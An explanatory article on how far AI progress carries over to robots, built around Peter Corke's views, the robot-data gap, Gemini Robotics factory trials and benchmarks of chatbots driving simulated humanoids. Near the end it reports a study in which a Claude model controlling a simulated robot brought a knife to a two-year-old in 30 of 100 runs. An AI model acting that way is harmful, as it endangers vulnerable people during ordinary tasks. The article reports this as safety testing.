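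The commenter called 24 months, or around late 2027, a conservative estimate for an industrial humanoid that could safely leave its cell. Brooks told readers not to expect it soon. Corke thinks people and humanoids may one day work together on physical tasks, but he gave no date.

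## How much of AI's progress does he think carries over to robots?

Corke is much more optimistic about AI than about humanoids. When Control Design asked him in 2025 what the next big thing in robotics was, he named AI and said it was "changing everything". He gave the interview before mid-May, so the systems he was judging are now well over a year old.

Corke thought that AI's progress carried over almost completely to understanding, and partly to movement. He said that AI solves "in one hit" the problems of understanding what the user wants and what is in the world, and that engineers were "making good progress" in connecting this understanding with working out how to move, so that one network acts as the robot's brain.

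He also said that AI coding assistants are transforming how people write software, which is a large part of any robot. He added that learned controllers, neural networks trained to produce a robot's movements, are replacing traditional ones such as the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. A PID controller sets a motor's effort with the formula u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt, where e is the gap between where a joint is and where it should be, and an engineer chooses the three constants. The first term increases the effort when the gap is large. The second builds up if the gap persists, for example because a heavy load makes the arm sag. The third reduces the effort as the gap closes, so that the joint doesn't overshoot. "Replacing" is a slight overstatement, because many neural networks only choose a target position, and a traditional controller still drives the motors to it.

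Corke noted that some people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, later this decade, but he neither endorsed nor rejected that date. Even if it doesn't arrive, he said, the power of current AI and its rate of improvement are "truly impressive". Children who were ten at the time will leave university in the late 2030s, and he said, "Frankly, I don't know what that world will look like." He wondered whether people would stop regarding engineering design as very important, as he thinks they have with arithmetic and spelling, and whether anyone would still need to frame the problem and check the results.

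### From a picture to a movement

The single network that Corke described is a vision-language-action model. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, explains how Google researchers developed the first one. In 2022 their SayCan system used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like "obtain a rag", but other software had to turn each step into movement. The next year they created RT-2 by taking a language model that could already handle images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations.

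Given the instruction "put the mug in the sink", a model of this kind works roughly as follows.

1. The software splits the instruction into words and parts of words and converts each one into a list of numbers.
2. It cuts the camera image into small patches and converts those into numbers too.
3. The network relates the words to the patches, so that "mug" becomes linked to the part of the image that shows the mug.
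4. The network outputs another set of numbers, which give the next position and rotation of the gripper.
5. Motors move the arm there, and the loop starts again with a new image.

The first three steps cover what Corke said AI solves all at once. The network learns most of what it needs for them from text and pictures on the web, before it controls a robot. The fourth step is the movement problem, for which RT-2 needed the robot demonstrations.

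Speed was a serious limit. The largest version of RT-2 ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. A mug sliding at 30 centimetres a second would travel 10 to 30 centimetres between commands. Some later systems divide the work between two models, instead of using the one brain Corke describes. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, that works out the steps of a task and passes them in ordinary language to a second model, which moves the robot.

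### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the movement problem will take much longer to solve than the success of chatbots suggests. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said humanoids would not be working as surgeons or butlers in two years, five years "or even 10 years".

Corke starts from the amount of text on the internet, which he treats as the amount used to train language models. He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read it all. At 250 words a minute, day and night, that would be about 13 trillion words. Robots have no comparable store of experience. Companies pay people to teleoperate robots and record what they do, but eight hours of work produces only eight hours of data. If the 10,000 to 20,000 robots that Musk wants for his Optimus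 Academy practised eight hours a day, they would take 15 to 30 years to collect 100,000 years of data.

The figure holds only if an hour of robot data is as useful as an hour of reading, which nobody has shown. Goldberg thinks the gap is larger, because movement is more complicated than language. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a sentence is a one-dimensional string drawn from about 20,000 common words, while a hand with fingers can move in about 20 independent ways. If each had just ten settings, the hand could take 10²⁰ poses, and a movement is a sequence of poses.

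This is a good reason to expect movement to be hard, but a poor way to estimate how much data robots need to learn it. A 20-word sentence drawn from a vocabulary of 20,000 words also has about 10⁸⁶ possible forms, and language models learned to write after seeing a tiny fraction of them. Most combinations of finger positions are useless, just as most combinations of words are nonsense.

The comparison also assumes that a robot must learn everything from robot data. RT-2 started from a model trained on ordinary text and pictures, which could already recognize a banana. If its 130,000 robot demonstrations lasted 30 seconds each, they came to about 1,100 hours, or roughly six weeks of continuous recording. RT-2 was far from doing housework, but it shows that text and pictures can supply part of what a robot needs.

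Many engineers hope to close the rest of the gap with video. Goldberg objects that a video of someone cracking an egg doesn't record the exact three-dimensional motion of the fingers or the commands that would make a robot's fingers do the same. Simulation can produce any amount of data, including these commands. Goldberg accepts that simulation works for running and backflips but says it has not worked for dexterity. The lettuce harvester trained in simulation fits this pattern, since most of its failures occurred in cutting and holding.

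Google DeepMind accepts that robots need a lot of physical data but says that efficient modelling and simulation can help (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026). It trained its Gemini Robotics 2 model on teleoperation, video and simulation, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*. The same report says that AI models still can't do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training. Google's partner Apptronik, which makes humanoids, has opened a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin to collect more real-world data (Abdullahi, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*, 2026).

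A few hundred demonstrations of one task can also teach a robot more than some experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the test's designer admits he "wildly underestimated" what a robot could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence trained robots to do both using only vision, which counts against Brooks's argument about touch. But robots trained this way learn one task at a time, and a home has hundreds of tasks.

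Goldberg's solution is to use conventional engineering to make a robot good enough to sell, then collect data while it works. Waymo does this with its robotaxis, and Ambi Robotics does it with machines that sort packages. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has a commercial interest in this approach. This approach should work well for improving a robot at the job it already does, but it is less clear how years of sorting packages would help a robot learn a different job, such as washing dishes.

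### Picking parts at Mercedes-Benz

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model so far on November 10, 2026. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box. Success rates were 30 to 100 percent higher, in relative terms, than for earlier models, and the robots worked 20 to 30 percent faster. Some single-task gains were much larger. According to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, success rose from 0 to 93 percent at closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75 percent at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0 to only 52 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

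Google DeepMind also tried the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, using Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid. The robot picked loose metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. A planning model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

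This strongly supports Corke's claim of "good progress", because a learned model moved a real robot's hands in a working factory without a person steering. However, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, points out that the company did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the pace of the line. The number of attempts matters a lot because it affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robot succeeded 48 times out of 50, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to 99 percent, while 960 out of 1,000 would narrow the range to about 95 to 97 percent.

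Even if the 96 percent figure is accurate, it may be too low for a production line. If it applies to each bracket and a container needs ten, the robot will fill about 66 percent of containers without a mistake. The brackets were also a narrow set of rigid parts, so the trial didn't test whether the robot can handle unfamiliar or soft objects. The trial also can't show whether a fixed arm would do the job better, which was Corke's doubt about humanoids in factories.

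### A chatbot in a humanoid's body

General-purpose language models, built mainly for writing and coding, can now also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

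The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Results varied enormously between tasks. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model also walked the robot to its goal every time. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes, so it succeeded in 21 of the 60 episodes on the other six tasks. Together, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and they got no laundry into the washing machine.

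The pattern fits Corke's distinction quite well. The models did best on tasks where working out the answer was hard but the movement was simple. They did worst at handling plates and cloth, which a home humanoid would do every day. But the 61 successes after five practice episodes per task suggest that general training can carry over to quite a lot of movement, which is a problem for a strict version of Goldberg's argument. The test used a simulator, so it didn't cover worn motors, poor camera images or the consequences of dropping a real plate.

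Another simulated contest, RoboColiseum, gave a similar result. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four general models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed a specialised model, Paimon, at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers added a hint to hold it by the handles, the robot lifted it properly with both hands.

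The gap in movement may be closing fast. Toropov's *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026) found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra, running on a real two-armed robot, succeeded 90 percent of the time in a test of selecting objects, against 30 percent for conventional control software. Each attempt cost about $5. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which tracks five benchmarks, reports that the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months, after rising from 17 to 25 percent over the previous year. Playground sells robot evaluations and so gains from interest in the field, but it also says that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

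Slowness is the most obvious obstacle for the general models. Williams writes that GPT-6 Astra has to pause for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. Those pauses are tolerable when a robot is stacking blocks but too long when it has started to fall. The model is also too large to run on board, so a robot would probably need a smaller one for when the internet connection fails.

Corke's claim about understanding also has a weakness. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. In 30 of 100 simulations, one model, Haiku 5.5, brought a knife to a two-year-old who had asked for it. The researchers designed the situations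 to provoke failures, so a household robot would make such mistakes much less often. Still, "in one hit" is too generous if understanding what is in the world includes recognizing that the person making a request is a toddler.
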